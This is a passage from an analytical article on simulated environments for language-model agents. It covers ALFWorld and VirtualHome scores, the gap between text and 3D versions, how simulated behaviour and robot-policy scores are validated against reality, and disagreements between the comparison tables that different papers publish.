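| Also without map and progress record | 31.0 / 51.8 | 26.4 / 51.4 | 43.7 / 67.8 |

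Agents that act at random score 1.2% on objects and 23.1% on attributes. The 1.2% corresponds to a single object out of 87 (29 objects in three runs). The attribute score is much higher, probably because some attributes have the right value from the start, such as a fork that is already clean. An attribute score of 50% is therefore only about 27 points better than acting at random.

Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 lost about half their object-level score without the reminders, while GPT-4o lost little. The logs show how this can happen. In a run without reminders, a janitor named Jake was holding a dirty fork when he remembered he had to move a chair. He dropped the fork and picked up the chair, then remembered the fork and went back to it. He kept switching between the two and finished neither job.

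With only three runs, the scores for individual parts are unreliable. GPT-4o scored higher on the plates and cutlery without reminders (77.8%) than with them (61.1%), but this is more likely chance than a real advantage. The models are also old by now. Wu and colleagues published these results in 2025 and didn't test any reasoning models, so the scores illustrate how the benchmark works but don't measure what current agents can do in it.

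### How much is left to measure in ALFWorld?

Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 98.7% as the best score on ALFWorld and 97% for a method called GiG. The 98.7% comes from *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026). Qu's agent keeps the facts it has checked separate from those it has guessed. It uses guesses to discard unpromising plans, but commits to a plan only if checked facts support it.

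The closest competitor in Qu's table, WALL-E 2.0, has 98.3%. Its scores by task type correspond to two failures in 134 tasks, and Qu's correspond to between one and two, so the 0.4-point difference amounts to less than one task. Qu also describes ALFWorld as saturated and calls the gains modest.

The number of attempts an agent had also matters. Qu's method solved 88% of the tasks at first and about 98% after three or four rounds of learning from failed episodes. If these episodes came from the same 134 tasks, the 98% figure measures how well the agent corrects known mistakes, and 88% is the better estimate of its success in a new household.

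Other agents have since solved every task. *ControlScope* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a DeepSeek model write a program for each task and a second model review it, with varying power to change it. The agents solved all 134 unseen tasks when the reviewer could only let the program continue or could also edit the next command. They solved 127 when it could replace the rest of the program. These tasks take place in only four rooms, so the seven failures may have fewer than seven separate causes.

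ALFWorld is also easier than it sounds. It comes with a hand-written expert that uses no language model and looks for objects where they are usually found. According to *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026), this expert solves 122 of the 134 unseen tasks (91%) and 116 of the 140 seen tasks (83%) within 60 steps. A language-model agent that scores 90% on the unseen tasks therefore does no better than the expert.

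Agents near the ceiling still differ in how much work they need. In another part of their study, Ning and colleagues used 87 tasks from 52 seen rooms and a more thorough reviewer:

| What the reviewer may do | Solved without repairs | Solved in the end | Solved within 20 actions | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| let the program continue | 79 | 85 | 68 | 42,481 |
| also edit the next command | 81 | 86 | 69 | 1,924,261 |
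| also replace the rest of the program | 85 | 87 | 76 | 1,261,096 |

The final scores are nearly identical, but the most powerful reviewer produced programs that needed fewer repairs and fewer actions. Compared with the weakest reviewer, it solved two more tasks but generated about 30 times as much text. The saved actions might justify the extra text for a robot with a slow arm, but someone paying for each token (a word or part of a word) would probably prefer the cheaper version.

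Smaller and older models still score well below the maximum. GPT-4o solves 78.4% of the tasks in *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) and 48.0% in *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), though the two papers use different set-ups. *HarnessX* (2026), which improves scaffolds automatically, raised the score of the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 44.0 points and that of the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 11.2 points.

Success rates for each task type help show where an agent fails, which an overall score can't do. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), Gemma 4 26B with a simple scaffold scored 20.1% overall. It solved 95.8% of the "pick and place" tasks but none of the 93 tasks that involve cleaning, heating, cooling or a lamp. The agent seems able to find and carry objects but gets stuck whenever it has to do something else with them, perhaps because it uses the wrong commands.

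Models are also far from solving every task in the 3D version. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on the Embodied Agent Arena, a collection of tasks. The agents saw camera images and had at most eight rounds to write code. Of 40 tasks from ALFWorld and its predecessor ALFRED, Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 30 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 29, while the three models with published weights each solved between four and eight. On the 20 ALFWorld tasks alone, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 45% and a DeepSeek model solved 20%. Each of those 20 tasks counts for five percentage points, so small differences mean little.

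### Current scores on VirtualHome

The Embodied Agent Arena also includes 21 VirtualHome tasks, in which the agents receive symbolic descriptions instead of images. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 15 of them (71.4%) and the DeepSeek model solved 12 (57.1%). All ten models solved the same seven tasks, so a third of the test doesn't distinguish between them.

VirtualHome has no single score to compare these with. Wizwand lists best results between 61% and 92% for tests with different names, such as following a series of instructions or planning in a changing home. It also lists a success rate of 9,140, presumably 91.40% without the decimal point. The tests differ in what the agent perceives and does. In *CausGround* (2026), for example, the agent sees three camera images at every step and chooses from 45 action templates, so a higher percentage there wouldn't mean an agent is better than Claude Opus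 5.5 in the symbolic version.

### Scoring abilities separately

A success rate doesn't show why an agent failed. In one of the household tasks that Huang, Zhao and colleagues describe, the agent had to put clean soap in a bathtub basin. The DeepSeek model cleaned the soap but put it in the bathtub, which is a different object from the basin in this simulator, and met one of three goal conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, but then moved the soap to the basin and met all three. A success rate would count DeepSeek's failure the same way if it had understood the goal but been unable to pick up the soap.

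The *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by testing four abilities separately, in VirtualHome and in another household simulator called BEHAVIOR:

| Ability | What the model receives | What it must produce | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | an instruction in plain English | formal goal conditions | agreement with the correct conditions |
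| Subgoal decomposition | the correct formal goal | a series of intermediate states | whether the series is feasible and reaches the goal |
| Action sequencing | the correct formal goal | a list of actions | whether the actions run and reach the goal |
| Transition modelling | descriptions of the available actions | their preconditions and effects | agreement with the correct rules, and whether a planning program can use them |

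For goal interpretation, the score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's conditions that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct conditions that the model found). Suppose the instruction is to sit on the sofa and listen to music. The correct conditions are that the CD player is plugged in, that it is on, and that the character is on the sofa. A model leaves out the sofa and adds that the lamp is on and that the character is holding a CD. Two of its four conditions are correct, so precision is 2/4. It found two of the three correct conditions, so recall is 2/3, and

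F1 = 2 · (1/2 · 2/3) / (1/2 + 2/3) ≈ 0.57.

Some household goals don't change the final state. For example, a room may look the same after someone has watched television. For VirtualHome, the interface therefore also accepts actions, such as "watch" or "drink", as goals.

Most usefully, each test starts from correct input. A model that misunderstands instructions still receives the correct formal goal in the action-sequencing test, so its first mistake doesn't lower its other scores. When a list of actions fails, the interface also records the type of error, such as a nonexistent object, a missing step, or steps in the wrong order.

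The drawback is that a real agent isn't given the correct input. It may do well on all four tests and still fail a complete task, because its small errors add up or because it has to search for objects whose location the tests would have given it. The separate scores are best used alongside the success rate. In the soap task, a researcher could give DeepSeek a formal goal that names the basin. If the soap then ended up in the basin, the original problem would have been that DeepSeek misinterpreted the instruction. If it still ended up in the bathtub, the researcher would have to look for an error in the planning.

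## How closely does each environment match the real world?

An agent that puts clean soap in the correct simulated basin could still fail in a real bathroom, where soap is slippery and nobody supplies a list of the objects in the room. "Real-world fit" can refer to this problem, but also to two others:

| Claim | Example for a simulated office | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The setting is familiar | there are desks, a kitchen and a receptionist | a description of the environment |
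| Behaviour resembles people's | agents take as many coffee breaks as real staff | records of real people |
| Scores predict real performance | the agent that does best in the simulator also does best in a real office | tests of the same agents in both places |

An environment can meet one of these standards and fail the others. For example, a bargaining game on a blank screen has hardly any setting, but agents playing it may make the same offers as people do.

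### What the published ticks measure

In the IndoorWorld table, the marks for real-world fit depend on the setting in all nine cases:

| Environment | Setting | Real-world fit |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, VirtualHome, C-WAH, TDW-MAT | homes | ✓ |
| Smallville | a small town | ✓ |
| Humanoid Agents | homes and workplaces | ✓ |
| IndoorWorld | an office | ✓ |
| MineLand | a landscape of blocks | ✗ |
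| AdaSociety | a grid with resources | ✗ |

The other two standards wouldn't produce this pattern. ALFWorld wasn't designed to imitate human behaviour, and Wu and colleagues cite no scores from real homes or offices.

The tick also doesn't depend on how much of the setting is simulated. IndoorWorld has one, although its creators acknowledge that its text engine leaves out all physical and visual detail. ALFWorld has one too, although its text version consists only of sentences. According to *TALES* (2025), a collection of text games, this version has become the standard in research on language models. Many published ALFWorld scores therefore come from a simulated household without shapes, weights or images.

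### The gap between text and 3D in ALFWorld

ALFWorld has text and 3D versions of the same households, so researchers can measure what the text version leaves out. Shridhar and colleagues trained the BUTLER agent on all six task types in text, then ran it in the 3D simulator without further training. They also tested it with perfect vision and control, giving it a correct list of the objects in view and letting it jump directly from place to place.

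| Condition | Success in seen rooms | Success in unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 40% | 35% |
| 3D with perfect vision and control | 37% | 26% |
| 3D with BUTLER's own vision and control | 19% | 10% |
| 3D with instructions in people's own words | 8% | 3% |

In seen rooms, BUTLER scored 21 percentage points lower in ordinary 3D than in text, and giving it perfect vision and control recovered 18 of those points. In unseen rooms, it scored 25 points lower, and perfect vision and control recovered 16. Most of the drop therefore came from trouble with recognizing objects and moving around, which the text version doesn't require.

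The remaining 3 and 9 points partly reflect rules missing from the text version, where an agent can, for example, put a large pot into a small microwave. Shridhar and colleagues also mention misidentified objects and collisions, but an agent with perfect vision that jumps from place to place should have neither problem. They trained eight agents and picked the one with the best text score, which probably makes that score slightly too high and may explain part of the gap.

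Results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Another agent, trained only on cooling tasks, solved 91% of the unseen ones in text, 27% in 3D with perfect vision and control, and 19% in 3D without them. Perfect vision and control recovered only 8 of the 72 points lost between text and 3D, so the text version must leave out something else that matters for cooling, perhaps that some objects don't fit in the fridge.

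Another simplification is the fixed wording of the instructions BUTLER learned from. Instructions from people included 66 verbs and 189 nouns it had never seen, such as "chill" and "rag", and its success rate fell by more than half (last row of the table).

An unrealistic environment can still be a good place to train. Shridhar and colleagues trained one agent in text and another in 3D for 50,000 episodes each, then tested both in 3D with perfect vision and control. The text-trained agent solved more tasks in unseen rooms (34.3% against 23.1%) but fewer in seen rooms (27.1% against 33.6%). Training in text was about seven times faster. The researchers suggest that an agent can learn the tasks more easily when it doesn't also have to deal with failed movements.

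Even the 3D version is much simpler than a real kitchen. To pick up a mug, the agent only has to mark it in the camera image, without controlling a gripper. The experiment measures the gap between two simulations, so the gap between text and reality is probably larger.

### Is the gap still there?

These results are from 2020, and BUTLER was a small network. Newer agents do much better in both versions, but most still score lower with images. *RoboAgent* (2026) tested a three-billion-parameter model in both versions. The model solved 77.6% of the tasks from images, compared with 92.1% (seen rooms) and 94.0% (unseen rooms) from text. It used the same high-level commands, such as "heat", in both versions, so the gap of about 15 points mainly reflects the difficulty of working from images. The model had trained on images from this simulator but not on ALFWorld's text descriptions, which should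 have made the gap smaller.

*RoboAgent* also lists GPT-4o scores of 24.0% from images, and 78.6% and 83.6% from text. These scores come from other papers, and some of the difference may be due to their set-ups.

*VIPER* (2025) offers one explanation for the gap. The text version numbers every object and gives the count, while an agent that sees only an image has to work this out. *VIPER*'s agent uses one model to describe the image and another to choose an action. It solved 75% of the tasks overall but only 53% of those with two objects. Reflexion, an agent that reads the text version, solved 91% overall and 88% of those with two objects. In one failure, *VIPER*'s agent picked up an apple instead of an egg because the description mentioned an apple but no egg.

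Better vision wouldn't solve everything, though. Using a much larger image model in *VIPER* changed the average by only about two points, while using a smaller model to choose actions lowered it from 72% to 57%.

*AsgardBench* (2026), a test of planning from images, argues that agents can do well in text versions like ALFWorld's by relying on what they already know from language or on the structured feedback. In its own tasks, images more than doubled the scores of all but the weakest models. A high score in ALFWorld's text version is therefore good evidence that an agent can plan household chores, but weak evidence that it could find objects by sight.

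### MineLand's limited senses

MineLand has a cross for real-world fit because its landscape of blocks looks nothing like a real place. Yu and colleagues would probably object, since they designed it for *ecological validity*, by which they mean that the agents' interactions closely resemble people's. For example, agents adapt to their surroundings and are limited by them.

The main argument in MineLand is that its agents, like people, have limited senses. Each agent sees the world from its own point of view. Distance, direction and obstacles limit what it sees and hears, and a chat message reaches only agents within a certain distance. An agent that wants to shear a sheep but can't see one has to look for one or ask somebody. Voyager, an earlier Minecraft agent, could get a target's location directly from the game without having seen it.

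Yu and colleagues contrast this with Smallville, whose point of view they call "omniscient and unrealistic". That criticism seems too harsh, because Smallville's agents can have outdated knowledge of places they have left.

One experiment tested the effect of vision by giving an agent 100 seconds to find the ocean, starting on a mountain. The agent succeeded in four out of five attempts with vision and two out of five without it. Successful attempts took an average of 46 seconds with vision and 82 seconds without it. This shows that the agent uses what it sees, but the experiment didn't compare limited vision with unlimited vision.

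The sheep task comes closer because it compares short and long view distances. Yu and colleagues explain that an agent with a short view distance can ask others for help, while one with a long view distance can go straight to a distant sheep. They don't report how often either happened.

The argument is reasonable. An office where everyone hears every conversation would be a poor place to study how news spreads, even if it looked realistic. But agents given human limitations may not respond to them as humans do. People can join MineLand with a keyboard or a virtual-reality headset, so researchers could easily test this by giving people and agents the same sheep task and comparing how long they search before asking for help.

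### What nine architects thought of IndoorWorld

IndoorWorld has a familiar setting, and Wu and colleagues asked nine practising architects whether its agents also behave realistically. This was a separate survey from the one in which 20 architects judged differences among occupants. The nine had between 3 and 15 years of experience and rated ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements, slightly shortened, were:

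| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Layout significantly affects occupants' behaviour and well-being | 4.7 |
| I would like to try the tool with my own layouts | 4.1 |
| The layout experiment helps reveal how designs affect behaviour | 4.0 |
| The drinks experiment gives useful insights for placing resources | 3.1 |
| The agents' behaviour reflects realistic office use | 3.0 |

Wu and colleagues publish only the averages, so a neutral average of 3.0 could mean that all nine architects were undecided or that they disagreed. The architects found competition for drinks less realistic than competition for meeting rooms or other workspaces.

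The architects gave the layout experiment 4.0 but the agents' behaviour 3.0, which is odd. If agents don't use an office as people do, their reaction to a new floor plan isn't a reliable guide to how people would react. The architects may have been rating the idea of such a tool more than the accuracy of its results. They already believed that layout matters, so they may have found an experiment that agreed with them convincing.

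The layout experiment used GPT-4o mini, a small model even in 2025, and agents might behave more realistically with a newer one. But higher ratings from the nine architects would still be opinions, and wouldn't establish that the layout results are accurate. To test that, Wu and colleagues would need to simulate an existing office and compare the time agents spend in each room with measurements of real staff.

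### Comparing agents with real people

Smallville's evaluation also relied on opinions. Park and several colleagues later interviewed about 1,000 people for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) and created an agent from each interview. Then they gave the people and their agents the same surveys and experiments.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers had them answer again two weeks later and divided each agent's accuracy by the consistency of the person it simulates. For example, if a woman repeats 80% of her earlier answers and her agent matches 60% of them, the agent's normalized accuracy is 0.60/0.80 = 75% (invented numbers). Without this correction, the agent would be penalized for failing to predict answers that the woman doesn't give consistently.

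Other studies compare simulated groups with real ones. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes one that repeated classic experiments with simulated participants, including Milgram's obedience study and the ultimatum game, and compared the overall results with published human data. The simulated participants were sometimes unnaturally accurate. Another study compared a simulated social network with real social-media data, looking at both what each user does next and which patterns appear in the whole network.

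Two groups can have the same average even when they behave differently. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose five people each have $10 to split and offer $5, $5, $5, $4 and $1, while five agents with the same sum all offer $4. The average offer is $4 in both groups. But if the second player always refuses offers below $2, one human pair gets nothing, while every pair of agents gets its money.

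According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, most studies that measured variance found less among agents than among people. IndoorWorld fits this pattern, since all 28 thirsty agents without a preference drank water.

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) proposes a more systematic test. Its platform, HumanStudy-Bench, turns published human studies into simulations. It uses only findings that have held up in follow-up research and checks whether a group of agents shows each effect. Once a study is on the platform, testing a new agent takes little effort, whereas a Turing-style test needs new human judges every time.

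Published studies may be in the language model's training data, so an agent that behaves like Milgram's participants may be either simulating obedience or repeating a famous result. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of how researchers validate such simulations, describes a study that helps distinguish the two. Researchers studying how much consumers will pay for products had the model answer as individual consumers who didn't know the experiment's purpose. They also asked it directly what effect the experiment would have. If only the direct question produces the correct effect, the model can state the result but doesn't simulate the behaviour behind it. Unpublished experiments would be an even better test.

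The evidence so far on whether language models behave like people is mixed. *"Hot-Blooded" vs "Cold-Blooded"* (2026), a study of simulated childhood aggression, cites research in which personality tests gave reliable results for language models with suitable prompts. It also cites findings that models are less sensitive than people when making decisions, and that larger models don't make more human-like choices. In surveys, most of the well-known models failed to show human biases consistently, and some changed their answers when only the formatting changed.

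*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for robustness audits because of this last problem. A simple audit would repeat a simulation with different wording, another language model and new random choices. For IndoorWorld's layout experiment, researchers could rephrase the five agents' profiles without changing their meaning. If the better floor plan then became the worse one, the original result would reflect the prompt's wording more than the building.

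Researchers have known about these problems for some time but haven't solved them. *ABSClaw* (2026), a system for building social simulations from real data, reports that recent surveys still list validation among the main challenges, along with linking individual behaviour to what happens in a whole society. For example, an agent could predict one office worker's lunch break quite well but be useless for predicting the queue in the cafeteria.

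### How well do simulations predict robots' scores?

Robotics researchers can check their simulators more directly by running the same control program, or policy, in the simulator and on a real robot. The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation. If *x*ᵢ is the real success rate of policy *i* and *y*ᵢ its simulated success rate, with averages *x̄* and *ȳ*, then

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²].

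A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real rank | Simulated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 2 | 3 |
| C | 50% | 70% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 20% | 30% | 4 | 4 |

The Pearson correlation is 1,775/1,875 ≈ 0.95. The Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. With *n* policies, no ties, and *d*ᵢ as the difference between a policy's two ranks, it is

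ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Researchers often add a third measure, the mean maximum rank violation, for which lower is better. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real score between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies (*SimFoundry*, 2026). Confusing two policies of similar quality therefore raises the measure less than confusing a good one with a bad one. In the example, only B and C are in the wrong order, and their real scores are 10 points apart, so the result is (0 + 10 + 10 + 0)/4 = 5 points.

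None of these measures shows that the simulated scores are 10 points too high on average. A high correlation means that the simulator is useful for comparing policies, but a policy that succeeds 90% of the time in simulation may not do so in reality. The correlation also depends on which policies are tested. Without A and D, it would be −1, because the simulator gets the order of the other two wrong. Including one excellent and one terrible policy makes it easy to get a high correlation, even if the simulator misranks the policies between them.

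The best recent result comes from *RoboWorld* (2026), which replaces the physical environment with a neural network that predicts what happens after each movement. For eight policies, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with RoboArena, a leaderboard of tests on real robots. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of eight would give a Spearman correlation of 0.976, so the two rankings are nearly identical. The comparison took 100 hours on an H100 AI chip. The correlation rose with the number of trials, which suggests that a few tests in a few scenes wouldn't have been enough.

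Other results are good but rest on fewer or easier tests. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block and grasping a mug, but its simulated scores were slightly too high. The starting positions in the test came from the same range as the simulator's training data, so the test didn't show how accurate the simulator would be in an unfamiliar kitchen. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked one task, putting a carrot on a plate, with three policies. Two succeeded in both simulation and reality, and the third failed in both.

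The real-world scores are also uncertain. *PolaRiS* (2025) built six pairs of matching real and simulated scenes and ran each policy 20 times in each real scene. If a policy succeeds 60% of the time, its measured rate over 20 runs has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Two policies 10 points apart could easily swap ranks by chance, even with a perfect simulator.

More real tests would help, but simulators are meant to reduce the need for them. As *X2Real* (2026) points out, researchers have few robots and many versions of a policy to compare. Some researchers get more data points by combining tasks. *H2RBench* (2026), for example, calculates its correlations over 16 method-task pairs. This can make a simulator look better than it is, because a simulator that only reproduces which tasks are hard would still score fairly well. *H2RBench* therefore also checks how the methods rank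 within each task.

These high correlations are for robot arms in simulators that imitate particular cameras and objects, and they don't apply to ALFWorld. Shridhar and colleagues trained a separate ALFWorld agent for each of the six task types. Across these agents, the same formula gives a correlation between scores in ALFWorld's text and 3D versions of −0.16 in seen rooms and 0.49 in unseen rooms. Six points are too few for a precise estimate, but the text score was clearly a poor guide to which tasks an agent could do in 3D. To find out whether either version predicts performance in a real kitchen, researchers would have to run several household agents on a real robot.

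### SimWorld's streets and couriers

*SimWorld* (Ren, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) is a newer environment that aims for realism in both physics and social life. It simulates whole cities using Unreal Engine 5, software for making video games. Objects have mass and inertia, so an agent can slide down a slope or trip over a step, which can't happen in Minecraft's simpler physics. Cars accelerate, steer and brake, and rain, snow and fog change what the agents see.

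SimWorld generates its cities automatically, starting with the roads, then adding buildings along them, then trees, benches and parked cars. Vehicles follow lanes and traffic lights, and pedestrians use pavements and crossings. At each junction, SimWorld picks their direction at random, using fixed probabilities. This makes the streets look lively, but the turns don't depend on where a driver or pedestrian is going.

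In the main experiment, 20 agents work as couriers for 5,000 steps. They bid for delivery orders, share orders, buy drinks to restore their energy, and can invest in a scooter to travel faster. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each averaged a profit of about 69 over three runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 42 with much less variation. GPT-4o mini earned nothing. The two most profitable models sometimes behaved strangely, for example by spending all their money on scooters they never used.

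Ren and colleagues rate environments in a comparison table for physical and social realism, which they describe as fidelity to real-world mechanics. They give SimWorld three plus signs, the highest mark. AI2-THOR, the simulator behind ALFWorld's 3D version, gets two, and the Minecraft environments get one. These ratings are more informative than a tick, but the researchers based them on their own judgment and give no measurements to support them.

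They also report no comparison with real traffic, real couriers or real earnings. They switched off the graphics in the courier experiment for efficiency, so the realistic light and weather had no visual effect on the results. The physics stayed on, but the language models chose only high-level actions, such as bidding for an order, while ordinary code controlled the walking and driving.

Courier work would suit a proper test because delivery companies record orders, routes and times. Ren and colleagues could recreate part of an existing city, give the agents a day's real orders, and compare their delivery times and choice of orders with the human couriers'. They could also check the unused scooters, since a real courier who had spent all their savings on one would probably ride it.

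## Do published comparison tables agree?

Ren and colleagues rate SimWorld's realism with three plus signs, while Wu and colleagues give IndoorWorld a tick. A reader can't tell from these marks which environment is more realistic, and most other published tables are no easier to combine.

Several other comparisons cover some of the same environments as the IndoorWorld table. Yu and colleagues compare MineLand with 15 other platforms in the full version of their table, in an appendix. *CREW-Wildfire* (Hyun, Waytowich and Chen, 2025) presents a simulator in which firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters fight wildfires, and compares it with five other environments. Ren and colleagues compare SimWorld with 12 others, and *SimWorld-Robotics* (2025), a sister project for robots, has its own table. *Virtual Community* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simulates people and robots in 3D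 scenes based on real cities, and compares its platform with others in the running text, without a feature table.

The overview below lists every environment that appears in at least two of the tables, with the marks most useful for comparing them. "Procedural" means that a program can generate new scenes.

| Environment | IndoorWorld tables | MineLand table | CREW-Wildfire table | SimWorld table | SimWorld-Robotics table |
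|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome | homogeneous agents, no needs, 18 actions | 40+ agents, no needs (Social version) | 7 agents, not heterogeneous | – | 25 human actions (version 2.0) |
| Smallville | heterogeneous agents, no needs | 25 agents, needs | – | – | – |
| MineLand | homogeneous agents, needs | 64+ agents, needs | – | – | – |
| MineDojo (Minecraft) | – | 1 agent, needs | – | procedural, realism + | – |
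| AI2-THOR (homes) | – | 6 agents, no needs | – | procedural, robots, realism ++ | procedural, robots |
| Habitat 3.0 (homes) | – | 2+ agents, no needs | – | not procedural, humans and robots, realism ++ | procedural, humans and robots |
| ThreeDWorld | 12 actions | – | – | – | 50 human actions |

Of the nine environments, only VirtualHome, Smallville and MineLand appear in a second table, so the marks for the other six can't be checked against another of these tables. Where two tables have a similar column, they often agree. For example, VirtualHome is marked as lacking needs in both the IndoorWorld and MineLand tables, and as lacking differences between agents in both the IndoorWorld and CREW-Wildfire tables. Where the tables disagree, the causes vary.

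### Smallville's needs and differences

The MineLand table gives Smallville a tick for physical needs, but the IndoorWorld table gives it a cross for human needs. The cross is correct, and the tick is an error even under MineLand's own definition. MineLand defines physical needs as simulated physiological needs, such as hunger or thirst, that influence agents' behaviour and require actions to fulfil. Smallville's agents eat because their schedule includes a meal. MineLand's appendix also cites Smallville as a simulator of daily life and states that such simulators "do not define their physical needs".

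The same column also makes MineLand look less original. Yu and colleagues present physical needs as one of MineLand's three key features, but all seven other Minecraft platforms in the table also have a tick, presumably because hunger is part of the game. The shorter table in the main text omits this column.

The conflict over Smallville's heterogeneity is within a single paper. Wu and colleagues give Smallville a cross for fine-grained heterogeneity in their main table but credit it with two of the four levels in an appendix. Both entries describe the same version of Smallville, so the conflict arises because they don't state what a tick requires. They may require all four levels, since they stress that IndoorWorld is the only compared environment with all four. If two were enough, Smallville would also get a tick, and IndoorWorld would no longer be the only environment with one.

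Papers also disagree about whether Smallville is an open world. The MineLand table gives it a tick, but the caption explains the column only as "Open-world or not". Ren and colleagues describe Smallville as a scripted, small-scale community that lacks open-endedness. They use "open-ended" to mean a world that a program can keep extending and that users can edit by describing changes in words. Smallville is a single town, so it doesn't meet this definition. "Scripted" seems unfair, though, since a language model writes the agents' plans.

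### How many agents can VirtualHome hold?

The CREW-Wildfire table gives VirtualHome a limit of 7 agents, while the MineLand table gives 40 or more. The figures probably differ mainly because the tables cover different versions. CREW-Wildfire cites the original from 2018, and MineLand lists VirtualHome-Social, the later version that C-WAH runs on. The tables may also define the limit differently. MineLand gives the approximate number of agents that a single PC can support, but CREW-Wildfire doesn't define its column. Neither paper explains where its VirtualHome figure comes from.

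The version of VirtualHome may also explain why it has a cross for partial observability in the CREW-Wildfire table. The same row has a tick for camera images, and an agent that sees only those images can't know what is in the next room. The cross is correct only if the agent also receives the graph of the whole home. It would be wrong for C-WAH, where agents have to search for objects.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues cite VirtualHome among platforms that typically handle only small groups or have limited physics. Their own platform typically supports 15 to 25 agents per scene, which is between the figures of 7 and 40 for different versions of VirtualHome. Whether VirtualHome's groups are small by comparison therefore depends on which version they mean.

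On the desktop computer that Yu and colleagues used, MineLand ran 32 agents with images and 128 without. The "64+" in their table therefore applies only to agents that can't see, although limited vision is another of MineLand's key features. With images, MineLand would be behind VirtualHome-Social's 40 or more, unless that figure is also for agents without images. CREW-Wildfire's limit of over 2,000 agents likewise describes what the simulator can run on a desktop computer. It doesn't include running a language model to control each agent, which would take much more computation.

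### Counts, scenes and bodies

The tables differ even more on the number of actions. ThreeDWorld, the simulator behind TDW-MAT, has 12 actions according to Wu and colleagues and 50 according to *SimWorld-Robotics*. For VirtualHome, the figures are 18 and 25. *SimWorld-Robotics* counts the actions of human characters and specifies version 2.0 of VirtualHome, so differences in definition and version may explain some of the gap. Its row for ThreeDWorld lists 50 human actions but has a cross for humans as agents, perhaps because the human characters are only background.

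Wu and colleagues write that IndoorWorld's 38 actions are more than twice as many as in any earlier environment they list. But the figures in *SimWorld-Robotics* would give ThreeDWorld more actions than IndoorWorld. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report over 2,000 actions for the human characters in Virtual Community, which use recorded movements. Two ways of walking could count as two actions there, while IndoorWorld has a single command for going somewhere.

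Habitat 3.0 is a clearer case. The SimWorld table gives it a cross for procedural generation and *SimWorld-Robotics* gives it a tick, although both list the same version under nearly identical column headings. Ren and colleagues support the cross by noting that Habitat 3.0 relies on 211 hand-crafted scenes. The tick is probably an error, unless *SimWorld-Robotics* also counts automatically placing objects in a fixed scene as procedural generation.

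Some columns have the same name but measure different things. In the IndoorWorld table, "agent type" indicates whether agents are homogeneous or heterogeneous. In the SimWorld table, it lists the bodies that agents can have, such as humanoid, robot or vehicle. IndoorWorld's janitors, receptionist and IT administrator would all be "humanoid" in the SimWorld table. A simulator with a human and a robot would have two types in that table even if both could perform the same actions.

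SimWorld's realism column has the opposite problem, because it combines physical and social realism in one mark. Genesis, a physics simulator, gets three plus signs, while Virtual Community gets only two, although it runs on Genesis and adds people with friends and daily schedules. Ren and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have marked Virtual Community down for its scenery, since Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their outdoor scenes lack detail. Separate marks for physical and social realism would show which one lowered Virtual Community's score.

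Zhang, Zhou and colleagues cite MineLand among studies "simplified to 2D or grid worlds", while Yu and colleagues mark it as a 3D space. Both are right, because Minecraft's landscape is a three-dimensional grid of blocks.

### A different winner in every table

In each of the four tables that introduce a new environment (IndoorWorld, MineLand, CREW-Wildfire and SimWorld), the new environment is the only one that has every feature:

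| Table | Columns that favour the new environment | Features that only the new environment has |
|---|---|---|
| IndoorWorld | differences among agents, needs | fine-grained heterogeneity |
| MineLand | number of agents and tasks, sociological experiments | none, but it has the most agents and tasks |
| CREW-Wildfire | number of agents, changing and unpredictable surroundings | stochastic dynamics |
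| SimWorld | generated cities, control through language | editing the world in plain language, open-vocabulary actions |

"Stochastic dynamics" means that chance affects what happens next, such as where a fire spreads.

The environments would score much worse in each other's tables. CREW-Wildfire would have crosses for human needs and life simulation in the IndoorWorld table, because it doesn't simulate hunger or life outside work. IndoorWorld would have a cross for low-level actions in the CREW-Wildfire table, because its agents can't control individual movements, and a blank entry for the physics engine in the SimWorld table.

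The choice of competitors matters as much as the choice of columns. Hyun and colleagues compare CREW-Wildfire with five environments, none of which supports more than eight agents, according to their table. The table omits MineLand, which had been available since 2024, and two earlier wildfire simulators, FireCommander and Hivex, which are probably the closest competitors. The text describes both simulators as relevant and complex but unsuitable for large teams of language-model agents. Including them in the table would have let readers see how much of CREW-Wildfire is new.

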